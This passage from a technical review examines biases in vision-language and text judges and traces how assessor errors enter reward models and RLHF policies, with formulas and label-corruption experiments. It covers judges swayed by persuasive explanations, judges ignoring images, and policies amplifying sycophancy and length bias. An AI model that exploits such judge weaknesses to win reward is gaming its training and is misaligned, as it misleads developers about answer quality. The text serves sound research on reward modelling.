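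Knowing the answers better only partly protected the judges from accepting wrong ones. On 70 easy questions, the judges were right 93% of the time when they answered directly, but they rejected only 84% of deliberately wrong answers. Persuasive explanations lowered the rejection rate to 77%. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of these questions correctly, yet its rejection rate still fell by about 7 points.

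Cai and colleagues also tested five one-sentence additions to the judge's instructions on ten judges. The two most effective were instructions to be conservative in accepting answers and to work out its own answer first. They increased the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers with persuasive explanations by a relative 25% and 13%. If the original rate was near 30%, the better instruction would raise it to about 37%, still below the 42% for wrong answers without any explanation. The effect varied between judges. The conservative instruction improved Gemma 3-12B's result by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.

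Two limitations affect the rejection rates. First, the team ran the commercial judges with the least reasoning each service allows, so the judges might do better with more, although the effect persisted when the team asked judges to reason before their verdict. Second, when four people checked a sample of 59 usable items, a majority accepted the official answer in 93% of cases, so a few of the "wrong" answers may be right. Because the same answers appear with and without explanations, such mistakes affect the rejection rates themselves more than the difference between the two conditions.

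### Scoring an answer without its image

An explanation can sway a judge more easily if the judge makes little use of the image. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested whether judges use the image, with 26 models and 1,804 samples from 29 existing benchmarks. Each judge scored a response from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the researchers removed or replaced the image, the question or both.

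A careful judge should give a description of two horses a much lower score if the photograph is solid black. The researchers measure this with a deviation score. If *y* is the original score and *ŷ* is the score after the change, it is

$$\text{deviation} = \text{average of } \frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}$$

over all samples with *y* above 1. The denominator is the largest drop possible. A response that goes from 9 to 3 gets a deviation of 6/8, or 0.75, and one that stays at 9 gets 0. The table compares a few judges, all but GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extended reasoning switched on. The last row averages all the tested configurations.

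| Judge | Black image | No question | Neither | Unrelated question | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

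Nearly every judge detected an unrelated question, which requires only comparing two texts, but many missed an unrelated image. GPT-4.1 mini lowered its score by only 16% of the possible amount when the image was unrelated to the response, and by 5% when the image was black. A judge that misses a completely different image is unlikely to catch one wrong colour reliably.

The gap between the strongest and weakest judges is much larger here than on the preference benchmarks. General ability doesn't explain it well, since GPT-5.1 was a strong model but reacted to a missing image far less than Claude Opus 4.5. Lee and colleagues suggest that how developers train a model matters. Extended reasoning usually helped, for example by raising Claude Opus 4.5's deviation for black images from 0.54 to 0.68, but it made Qwen3-VL-8B less reliable overall.

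Some low scores are less worrying than others. A description of a photograph often makes clear what the question was, so a judge may reasonably still give it a high score when the question is missing. This could be why even Gemini 3 Pro scored only 0.28 on the missing-question test. A black image is also an unusual input, and a judge that must give a number cannot report the problem.

To test the second concern, the researchers let three judges decline to give a score, which the judges did in 7% to 26% of cases. In the cases they still scored, the average deviation for missing inputs was even lower, falling from 0.38 to 0.18 for Qwen3-VL-8B. That judge probably declined many of the cases in which it would otherwise have cut the score, leaving those in which it had failed to detect the problem. Some judges therefore give confident scores without evidence even when they can decline.

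Instructing Qwen3-VL-8B to inspect the question, image and response separately before combining the findings raised its overall reliability from 0.66 to 0.73. The same instructions raised LLaVA-Critic-7B's reliability by less than 0.01.

### Misreading the image or following the text

A judge that prefers the blue-fence caption may have mistaken the colour of the fence, or it may be able to identify the fence as red and still prefer the wrong caption. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took correct responses and changed a visual detail, such as a colour, count or position, while leaving the reasoning intact. They recorded an error whenever a judge failed to score the correct response above the altered one, then asked the same judge a direct question about the image. They attributed the error to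 perception if the judge got that question wrong too, and otherwise concluded that it had followed the response text instead of the image.

| Judge | Correct order | Misread the image | Read the image correctly but followed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after targeted training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

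Both untrained judges made more than half of their errors in cases where they could answer the question about the image when asked directly, so better image perception alone would not remove those errors. The exact share is uncertain because a judge can guess the answer to a direct question, and because ties also count as errors. A judge that gives both horse captions an 8 hasn't necessarily followed the text of either.

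When the altered response had flawed reasoning as well as a wrong visual detail, the untrained judges rejected it more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy dropped by over 10 points when only the visual detail was wrong. A judge can therefore appear to check images well on a benchmark where visual errors usually come with poor reasoning.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern, in which judges often favoured the more informative answer even when they could recognise that it conflicted with the image. The researchers had the judge first correct the visual errors in the candidate answers, then compare the originals with the corrected version. For the horse captions, the judge would write "red fence" before deciding which caption comes closer. The method reduced the bias by up to 17% and improved the judges' performance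 by up to 9.8%.

Park and colleagues tried to remove the bias through training. They made 3,000 sets of three responses, one correct, one with a visual error and one with errors in both vision and reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the judge for ranking the responses in that order. As the table shows, errors that came from following the text fell by almost half, and misreadings by a little under a third.

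Agreement with people improved much less. On a separate benchmark with human judgments, Flex-Judge's pairwise accuracy without ties rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. The same training raised Qwen3-VL-4B from 66.3% to 69.1%, still below GPT-4o's 73.6%. When each method used 10,000 examples, Flex-Judge reached 64.1% with ordinary preference pairs and 64.8% with the new data, so most of the gain didn't depend on the new data.

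The results on altered responses may also be too favourable. A language model produced the altered responses for training, and the test responses contain similar alterations. A judge could learn to recognise these alterations without checking the image, as reward models trained on POVID did. Testing the judge on natural mistakes, from models not used to make the training data, would show whether it had learned to check images.

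### Position, length and self-preference

Researchers have long documented three simpler biases in text judges: towards answers in a certain position, towards longer answers and towards the judge's own answers. Lee and colleagues found all three in vision-language judges, and length had a stronger effect than position. Some judges strongly preferred a wordier version of a response even when the meaning was the same.

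Position bias can distort a benchmark result as well as a label. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original evaluation of R1-Reward, a generative reward model, always put the chosen response first. When they evaluated the model again, it scored 50.8% on VL-RewardBench. Part of that low score comes not from position bias but from responses that repeated endlessly and contained no usable verdict.

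*PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports figures for language-model judges such as Llama 3.3, which work on text. When asked to compare the overall quality of two answers, shown in both orders, the judges chose the same answer 70.3% of the time. They picked whichever answer came first in 16.4% of comparisons and whichever came second in 5.4%. A developer who runs both orders can discard pairs where the choice follows the order.

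Length is harder to handle, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests vision-language judges in several languages, therefore counts a preference for length as a bias only if the longer answer is wrong. *PRIMEAPE* found that when people called a pair a tie but a judge chose one of the answers, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, but Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less.

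When a judge rates its own answers highly, as GPT-4V did in VLFeedback, it is hard to tell whether it favors them or they are better. To separate the two, *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* subtracts the average human score for each model's answers from the judge's average score. The GPT-4o judge overrated answers from GPT-5, which is in its own model family, by 0.85 points, more than those of any other model. It scored the open models accurately or too strictly. The Gemini 3 judge overrated every model, by between 0.36 and 1.08 points, which looks more like general leniency than self-preference.

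A judge that overrates every answer by the same amount doesn't change the order within a pair, but one that overrates a particular model family can change it when the two answers come from different models. DT2IT-MRM mostly avoids this problem by using a single writer for each question.

### Do judges make the same mistakes?

Developers often combine several judges by majority vote, which removes an error only if most of the other judges get that pair right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often errors coincide. Among ten language-model judges, the average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.21. They estimate that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for averaging correlated measurements gives the same result:

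$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

With this correlation, the value cannot exceed 1/0.21, or about 4.8, however many judges a developer adds. Errors coincided even more among the most accurate commercial models, including those from different companies, so choosing judges from several providers protects less than one might expect.

The effect on labels depends on how the errors overlap. Suppose nine judges each get 30% of pairs wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10% of pairs. If all nine are wrong together on 8% of pairs and make independent errors on the rest, with each judge's error rate still 30%, the majority is wrong on about 12%. The correlation between the judges' errors is then about 0.2, close to what Hossain and colleagues found. Voting still removes most of the errors in this example, but adding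 more judges cannot bring the error rate below 8%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine language models did little or no better than its best single member, and sometimes did worse. Unanimous verdicts were also much weaker evidence than they appeared.

Both studies concern language-model judges, so their figures may not carry over to judgments about images. JUPE offers indirect evidence that image judges share errors too. Plausible explanations lowered the threshold of 12 of its 14 judges, which came from five model families, but this doesn't establish that the judges accepted the same wrong answers. *MM-JudgeBias* likewise found that most judges did not react strongly to a missing image.

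If judges share a tendency to accept wrong answers, that alone can make voting harmful. The average judge in JUPE accepted about 70% of wrong answers that came with a plain explanation. If such judges erred independently, a majority vote of three would accept 78% of those answers, and a vote of nine would accept 90%. The true figures would differ because real answers vary in difficulty, but voting improves labels only where most judges are already right.

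## How does an assessor's error enter the reward model?

Training a reward model is somewhat like taking a vote, but it pools labels from many similar pairs instead of several verdicts on one pair. If most labels on pairs like the two horse captions favour the true caption, the reward model learns to score true captions higher. The harm from an assessor's errors therefore depends on which pairs they affect as well as how many there are. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough model, the learned score difference for a pair matches how often the labels favour each answer, so the effect of an error can be calculated.

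### Errors that fall at random

Suppose an assessor chooses as people would but then reverses a random share *e* of its labels, whatever the answers contain. Let *p* be the chance that a person prefers the red-fence caption. That caption gets the label if it won and the assessor left the label alone, with probability (1 − *e*)*p*, or if it lost and the assessor reversed the label, with probability *e*(1 − *p*). Adding the two gives

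$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the same formula. If the true score difference is 2, *p* is 88%. With *e* = 0.2, the red-fence caption gets 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88, or 73%, of the labels. The reward model fits this share and learns a difference of log(0.73/0.27), about 0.99. Even if people chose the red-fence caption every time, it would get only 80% of the labels, so the learned difference for any pair cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. Li and colleagues, who supplied the horse captions, derive the same limit in a simplified model of edited captions in which a share *e* of the originals is wrong.

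| Flip rate *e* | Red-fence caption wins | Learned difference | Largest possible difference | Labels needed near a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.00 | No limit | 1× |
| 10% | 80% | 1.42 | 2.20 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 73% | 0.99 | 1.39 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 65% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.41 | 25× |

The red-fence caption keeps a majority in every row. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives *p̃* − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − ½), so the caption people prefer keeps its majority as long as *e* is below one half. *ROPO* (2024) proves the corresponding result for DPO. Clear preferences shift the most. At a flip rate of 20%, a preference of 88% falls by 15 points and a preference of 55% falls by 2.

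Pairwise accuracy barely falls because the order survives. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that text reward models kept most of their accuracy until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped, while the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. The formula predicts that a flip rate of about 20% halves a true difference of 2. Wu measured 16% for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. A reported noise rate may not be the flip rate *e*. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones, half of which are correct by chance, so its setting with 50% random labels corresponds to *e* = 0.25.

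Random errors also raise the number of labels needed for training. Suppose people prefer one caption 55% of the time. The reward model has to detect a 5-point lead over an even split, and with *n* labels the observed share has a standard error of about 50/√*n* points. The lead equals two standard errors at about 400 labels. A flip rate of 20% shrinks the lead to 3 points but barely changes the standard error, so the same certainty takes about 1,100 labels. Near a tie, a flip rate of *e* multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2*e*)², which is 2.8 here.

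Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound with this factor for a loss that corrects for a known flip rate. With the ordinary loss, extra labels make the ranking more certain, but the score differences stay compressed.

Compression doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, it increases the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference policy relative to the reward, so the policy improves less. Small differences are multiplied by about 1 − 2*e*, which a developer could compensate for by lowering β, but large differences shrink more. At a flip rate of 20%, a true difference of 2 becomes 0.99 and a true difference of 4 becomes only 1.32, so the reward penalizes the worse of two errors only a little more.

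### Why the choice of pairs starts to matter

Shrinking each difference separately breaks the Bradley-Terry rule that score differences add up. Suppose captions A, B and C have true scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the flip rate is 20%. The labels imply a difference of 0.99 between A and B and 0.99 between B and C, or 1.97 in total before rounding. But the labels on A and C imply a difference of only 1.32, so no set of scores for the three captions can fit all three differences.

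Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyze how training uses such labels. Apart from a constant, the loss is the average KL divergence between the observed preferences and the model's predictions, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The scores therefore depend on which pairs the developer compared. For example, A ends up 1.97 above C if the data contain only comparisons of A with B and B with C, but the best compromise is 1.58 if all three pairs are equally common.

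The reward model can even score a worse caption above a better one. Suppose a fourth caption, D, has a true score of 3, and the labels compare it only with B. D then scores 0.57 above B and so 1.56 above C. If the labels compare A only with C, A scores 1.32 above C and ranks below D, although A's true score is higher. Adding an equal number of direct comparisons between A and D restores the right order. Random errors thus preserve the order of answers that the labels compare directly, but not necessarily the order of the rest. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared features, which probably reduces the effect.

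### Errors that recur with a feature

Now suppose the assessor adds a bonus *c* to any answer with some feature, such as a plausible explanation. Let *f* be 1 for answers with the feature and 0 for the others. The chance that the assessor prefers the first answer is

$$\sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2) + c\,[\,f(y_1) - f(y_2)\,]\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with *r* + *c·f* in place of *r*. The labels contain no separate information about *r*, so with enough labels the reward model converges to *r* + *c·f*, up to an added term that depends only on the prompt. *ABC-Align* (2026) uses a biased teacher of this form in its simulations.

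If a true caption has *r* = 1 and no explanation, and a false one has *r* = 0 and a plausible explanation, people prefer the true caption σ(1), or 73%, of the time. With *c* = 1.5, the assessor effectively scores the true caption 1 and the false one 1.5, so it prefers the true caption only σ(−0.5), or 38%, of the time. The false caption therefore wins 62% of comparisons, give or take 5 points in a sample of 100 labels and half a point in a sample of 10,000, so a reward model trained on more of these labels learns the wrong order more reliably.

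The false caption wins whenever the bonus exceeds the true caption's lead. A bonus of 1.5 is larger than the JUPE results suggest for an average judge. That judge's estimated drop in accuracy from 65% to 55% corresponds to a *c* of about 0.4, which would reverse close pairs but not a pair with a true lead of 1.

A developer can't detect the bias from the assessor's labels alone, because the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model predicts further labels from the same assessor well. Detecting it requires judgments from another source on pairs chosen to expose it. On text pairs designed for this purpose, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations.

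Shortcuts can have a similar effect even when every label is correct. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on labels from a known true reward. In one task, a robot feeds a person, and in most of the training examples the spoon approaches the mouth from the front. The learned reward gave higher scores for moving the spoon further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the head. It ranked 97.6% of the test pairs correctly, but the robot trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward.

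More examples with the spoon behind the head should help there, because their labels would be right. Wider coverage doesn't help in the same way when the assessor is biased, because the assessor gives the same bonus when it labels the new pairs.

### What the policy does with the bonus

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how optimisation carries a bias from the reward model to the policy. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. A behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average exp(*r*/β) than the others.

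Suppose the reference policy writes the true caption and the false, explained caption equally often, and β is 0.5. A reward model trained on correct labels lowers the share of false captions from 50% to 12%. With random errors at a rate of 20%, the true caption's lead shrinks from 1 to 0.57, and the share of false captions falls only to 24%. The systematic error with *c* = 1.5 raises that share to 73%. In this example, random errors reduce the policy's improvement, while the systematic error makes the policy worse than it was before training.

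Small biases can matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers whether distressing work could shift annotators' preferences. It has no direct evidence that this happens, but its calculation applies to any shared bias. If a bias moves the preference for one answer from 50% to 53%, the learned reward difference changes by only 0.12. The policy's odds of writing the favoured answer then rise by a factor of exp(0.12/β), which is 3.3 when β is 0.1.

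Best-of-N is just as sensitive, because it picks the answer the bias favors whenever the samples include one. If one in ten of the policy's captions is false and has an explanation, and the rest are true and have none, best-of-16 returns a false caption 81% of the time. If the policy never writes false captions with explanations, neither method can amplify the bias.

### How many human labels restore the order?

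Mixing a few human labels into a large automatic dataset seems an obvious remedy, but Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that it does not generally correct the bias. The same pair of captions shows why. Let *h* be the human share of all labels on pairs of this kind. The true caption wins a share of

$$h\,\sigma(1) + (1-h)\,\sigma(-0.5) = 0.731\,h + 0.378\,(1-h)$$

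To come out ahead, it needs more than half of the labels, which requires

$$h > \frac{0.5 - 0.378}{0.731 - 0.378} \approx 0.35$$

The captions tie at a share of 35%, and recovering half of the true difference takes 69%. The share needed for a tie rises with the bonus *c* and falls as the true caption's lead grows. It is 62% if *c* is 3, and 85% if *c* stays at 1.5 but the true caption leads by only 0.2.

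The calculation assumes that the human annotators are unbiased, that every label has the same weight, and that the reward model can fit this kind of pair separately from others. If the annotators also favor plausible explanations, the required share is higher, and if they favor them strongly enough, no share is sufficient.

VLFeedback has 399,400 automatically labelled pairs, and LLaVA-RLHF has 10,000 human-labelled ones. If every pair in both were of this kind, combining the datasets would reduce the false caption's lead from 0.50 to 0.46. Reversing that lead would take about 212,000 human labels, more than the 120,000 pairs in MM-RLHF.

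Fewer labels are enough if the developer knows which pairs need them. If 1% of the automatic pairs, about 4,000, have an explanation only on the false caption, some 2,100 human labels on such pairs would restore the correct order. If the same 2,100 labels were spread at random over the whole dataset, only about 21 would fall on those pairs. Developers can also use human labels to estimate the bias rather than to outnumber the biased labels, as in the method Xia and colleagues propose.

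### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Suppose that in 80% of pairs neither caption has an explanation, and that in the other 20% only the false caption has one. A perfect assessor would always choose the true caption. The table compares three imperfect assessors with the same accuracy. The learned lead is the true caption's score minus the false caption's score. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of right labels to wrong labels.

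| Type of error | Wrong labels, plain pairs | Wrong labels, pairs with an explanation | Overall accuracy | Learned lead, plain pairs | Learned lead, pairs with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 20% | 80% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Dependent on the item | 15% | 40% | 80% | 1.73 | 0.41 |
| Systematic | 5% | 80% | 80% | 2.94 | −1.39 |

Given enough of the random assessor's labels, a reward model learns to order every pair correctly, so it becomes more accurate than the assessor. A model trained on the systematic assessor's labels misorders every pair that has an explanation. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as the assessor's, and its larger score margin on plain pairs makes it look more decisive.

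In the middle row, the error rate depends on the item, as it would if explanations made a pair harder to judge without fully deceiving the assessor. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each item *x* its own error probability ρ(*x*). The expected training loss on that item is (1 − ρ(*x*)) times the loss with the right label plus ρ(*x*) times the loss with the wrong one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a similar probability from the answers' lengths, the predictability of their text and the gap between their rewards.

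When the assessor's error probability is below one half, the reward model still ranks the compared answers correctly, but the gap between their scores shrinks most on the hardest pairs. Training a policy on these scores therefore rewards improvement least where the assessor is least reliable. If the error probability is above one half for a recognisable kind of pair, the reward model learns the wrong order for that kind, as it does from the systematic assessor.

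Pan and colleagues also estimated how many labels are wrong in existing text datasets. They used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels when they conflict with a trained model's predictions. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, which come from people, and 6% of those in UltraFeedback, which come from a language model. A consistent bias is easy to predict, so the tool would leave most of the resulting errors unflagged. These figures therefore don't establish that the language model made fewer mistakes.

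### When training averages errors out

A reward model can average out errors only across pairs that it treats as alike. The reward model in the table could distinguish pairs with an explanation from plain ones. A model that could not represent explanations would treat all the pairs as one group, in which 80% of the labels are right. It would learn the correct order for every pair, even from the systematic assessor.

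*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) limits its reward model to a fixed list of described behaviours, which leaves less room for a bias that depends on anything else. An assessor's bias about a listed behaviour can still enter the model. The researchers fitted the reward model to the preferences of Gemma, an open model from Google, which judged answers by the constitution for Anthropic's Claude. That constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted reward for sycophancy was positive.

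An ordinary vision-language reward model has no such restriction. It can easily represent length, tone and the presence of an explanation, so it is likely to learn an assessor's bias towards any of them. Random misreadings of the image are more likely to cancel out, provided there are many similar pairs and training stops before the network memorises individual labels.

### A reward model that labels its own training data

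Some developers use a reward model to label new pairs and could then train its successor on them. Suppose the current model scores the false, explained caption 0.5 above the true one. If the developer samples labels from the model's probabilities, about 62% will favor the false caption. The model already predicts this share, so training on these labels would, on average, leave the score gap unchanged.

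More often, the developer marks the higher-scoring answer as chosen. The false caption is then always marked as chosen, and each update widens its score margin, from 0.5 to perhaps 2 or 3 after enough training. The margins of correctly ordered pairs grow in the same way, so the model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. Discarding pairs with close scores removes doubtful labels but keeps the model's confident errors.

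Retraining can still remove scattered errors. If the old model misorders a few pairs but orders many similar ones correctly, a new model may learn the correct order from the majority. If the error recurs in most of the similar pairs, the new model may learn the error instead. The new labels come entirely from the old model's scores, so they add no information about the photograph that could correct it.

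Removing such an error requires outside evidence, such as human labels, reference answers or an assessor with different weaknesses. When annotators correct rankings that a reward model has filled in, as at ByteDance Seed, they have to catch a recurring error more than half of the time to reverse it. If they correct 40% of the pairs in which the false caption ranks first, that caption still ranks first in 60% of the labels, and the next reward model learns the same wrong order by a smaller margin.

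Li and colleagues sampled captions from the policy, labelled them with inexpensive automatic verifiers separate from the reward model, and retrained the reward model on the resulting pairs. Selecting captions with the retrained model lowered hallucination by 5.1 points on CHAIR compared with the policy's ordinary output, although the reward model's accuracy fell on every reward benchmark. The method can correct only errors that the verifiers detect. If a verifier checks objects but not colours, a reward model that prefers a caption wrongly describing a fence as blue will still prefer it after retraining.

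## What happens in experiments when training labels are wrong?

If the calculations above are right, random errors should shrink the score differences but leave most pairs in the right order. Researchers can test this by reversing a known share of the labels in an existing preference dataset, training a reward model on the result and measuring its accuracy on test pairs with unaltered labels. The controlled experiments below all use text, but a less controlled one from the work on DT2IT-MRM uses images.

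### Accuracy under random flips

In 2024, Shen and colleagues ran one of the earlier experiments on wrong labels, flipping 30% of the training labels in four text datasets. Their reward models, which had 350 million to seven billion parameters, kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy.

Those percentages make the results look better than they are, because random guessing also orders some pairs correctly. If a reward model trained on correct labels orders 70% of pairs correctly, guessing would order 50% correctly and so keep 71% of that accuracy. A model that keeps 78.9% would order about 55% of pairs correctly, losing about three quarters of the original advantage over guessing.

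The 78.9% figure is for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on HH-RLHF. The chat version of Llama 2 kept 92.7% on the same dataset, but Meta had already trained it partly on HH-RLHF, so it may have learned the original preferences before they were corrupted.

Wu repeated the experiment on HH-RLHF in 2026 with more corruption levels and several training runs at each. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, a small text model with 86 million parameters, by 0.9 points. Swapping 20% lowered it by 2.5 points, and 30% by 4.5. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to chance. The average score margin fell much faster. It halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion parameters.

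Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of HH-RLHF's original labels are also wrong. If the original error rate is 12%, swapping 16% of the labels at random raises it to about 24%. The swap rates therefore understate how much error the models tolerated.

Many verdicts can change even when accuracy drops only slightly. On 11% of the test pairs, the model trained with 10% of its labels swapped gave a different verdict from the one trained on clean labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may not be due to the swapped labels, because training is partly random and even two models trained on clean labels would differ on close pairs.

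The errors mostly made the model less confident. The share of test pairs that DeBERTa ordered correctly with high confidence fell from 39% with clean labels to almost zero at 50% corruption, while the share it got wrong with high confidence did not grow. The formula for random flips predicts this pattern. Shen and colleagues found that the same effect can bring predicted success rates closer to actual ones. For one reward model, flipping 30% of the labels lowered the average gap between the two from 0.183 to 0.086, which suggests that the model trained on clean labels had been overconfident.

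A statistical test can detect damage that doesn't show up in accuracy. When Wu compared corrupted and clean models pair by pair, a standard test detected the corruption in 64% of comparisons at a swap rate of 10%, and in all of them at 20%. The test requires a clean model for comparison, so a developer who has only the corrupted labels can't run it.

### Random labels and flipped labels

*Beyond Binary Preferences* seems to report a much larger drop in accuracy. Its reward model, built on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, was trained on labels graded on a seven-step scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for text reward models, from 84.3% to 75.7%.

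Replacing half of the labels with random ones corresponds to a flip rate of only about 25%, because some random labels are right by chance. On a seven-step scale, a random label falls on the wrong side in three cases out of seven and on a tie in one. The replacement therefore reverses about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties. Counting each tie as half a reversal gives a total of 25%.

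Accuracy with clean labels also differs between the studies, at 84.3% in one and roughly 67% in the other, so a fairer measure is the fraction of the margin above chance that remains when labels are wrong.

| Study and corruption | Equivalent flip rate | Loss of accuracy (points) | Lead over chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, 10% swapped | 10% | 0.9 | 95% |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences*, 25% random | 12.5% | 3.9 | 89% |
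| Wu, 20% swapped | 20% | 2.5 | 86% |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences*, 50% random | 25% | 8.6 | 75% |
| Wu, 30% swapped | 30% | 4.5 | 74% |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences*, 75% random | 37.5% | 12.1 | 65% |

On this scale, the two studies nearly agree, despite using different models, datasets and tests. The agreement is partly luck, since the results in *Beyond Binary Preferences* vary from run to run. For example, accuracy on reasoning fell from 80.4% to 61.9% when half the labels were random, then rose to 72.4% when three quarters were random.

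The same researchers tried a milder corruption, moving labels one step up or down the scale. Accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they moved every label. They call this "systematic shift noise", but each label moved up or down at random, so the error isn't systematic in the sense used here. A one-step move also can't reverse a preference, because "slightly better" becomes either a tie or "better". The result shows that a reward model doesn't need precise grades, which is useful when annotators disagree about the strength of a preference. It doesn't apply to an assessor that favours the wrong answer.

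### The same flip rate on three datasets

The accuracy lost at a given flip rate varies more than the curves in the table might suggest. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) found this in *Two Minds Better Than One* when they trained the same three-billion-parameter model on three text datasets with 20% or 40% of the labels flipped and measured its percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
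|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8 | 70.2 | 66.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |

Flipping 20% of the training labels lowered performance by 14.4 points for Skywork-Reward, a carefully filtered dataset of 80,000 pairs, and by less than one point for HH-RLHF. Skywork-Reward had been the best dataset, but after the flips it was slightly worse than UltraFeedback.

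A model trained on Skywork-Reward has more accuracy to lose, but that explains only part of the gap. With 20% of labels flipped, it kept 57% of its lead over chance, while the model trained on HH-RLHF kept 95%. Dataset size is not a good explanation either, because the model trained on UltraFeedback, which is smaller than Skywork-Reward, held up well. Perhaps the filtering left many pairs whose answers differ in subtle ways, which a model can learn only from consistent labels. The experiment can't confirm this, but it shows that tolerance for wrong labels on one dataset is a poor guide to tolerance on another. Adding careless labels may do the most harm to a dataset that was carefully labeled.

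The measured loss in accuracy also depends on the test set. With 40% of the training labels flipped, accuracy fell about eight points on HH-RLHF's own test pairs, from 68.1% to 60.0%, and two points on RewardBench.

### When errors fall on particular pairs

An automatic assessor's errors are rarely spread evenly across a dataset. Wu tested one kind of uneven error by swapping the labels on 30% of the training pairs, chosen by score margin. Swapping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned and changed its ranking of 40% of the test pairs. Swapping those with the largest margins changed 23%, about the same as swapping 30% at random.

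Wu found, with both DeBERTa and Gemma, that reversing the labels of close pairs did more harm than reversing those of the clearest pairs. If this holds in general, it is a problem for automatic labelling, because assessors are most likely to err on close pairs. But the result is hard to reconcile with how reward models learn. The label of a close pair is already nearly random, so reversing it should remove little information. Reversing the clearest pairs should do more harm, because it teaches the model that obviously worse answers are better. The paper's explanation, that close pairs contribute most to learning, does not resolve this conflict. Someone should repeat the experiment, with margins from an independent source, before developers rely on the result.

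Corrupting the labels also strengthened the correlation between a reply's length and its score. In the DeBERTa model, it rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped. At 50%, the scores had shrunk towards zero, but their rank correlation with length reached 0.39. Random swaps don't favour long replies, so this preference probably comes from the pretrained model or from chance in training, and shows up more clearly once the labels no longer counteract it. A reward model with 50% accuracy may therefore still have a systematic preference, such as for longer replies, which an optimiser can exploit.

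Labelling errors that always favour one feature do more damage than random errors. In the VLFeedback experiment described earlier, the policy became worse at perception when the labels always ranked GPT-4V's answer or the longest answer highest. Random labels would not have pushed the policy in a consistent direction.

### Adding public image data without checking it

Zhang and colleagues did not deliberately corrupt any labels in the experiment with their DT2IT-MRM dataset. They started with 470,000 pairs, of which 337,000 came from the five-step process described earlier. The other 133,000 came from people's comparisons of generated images, which the team rewrote as questions about which of two images fits a text better.

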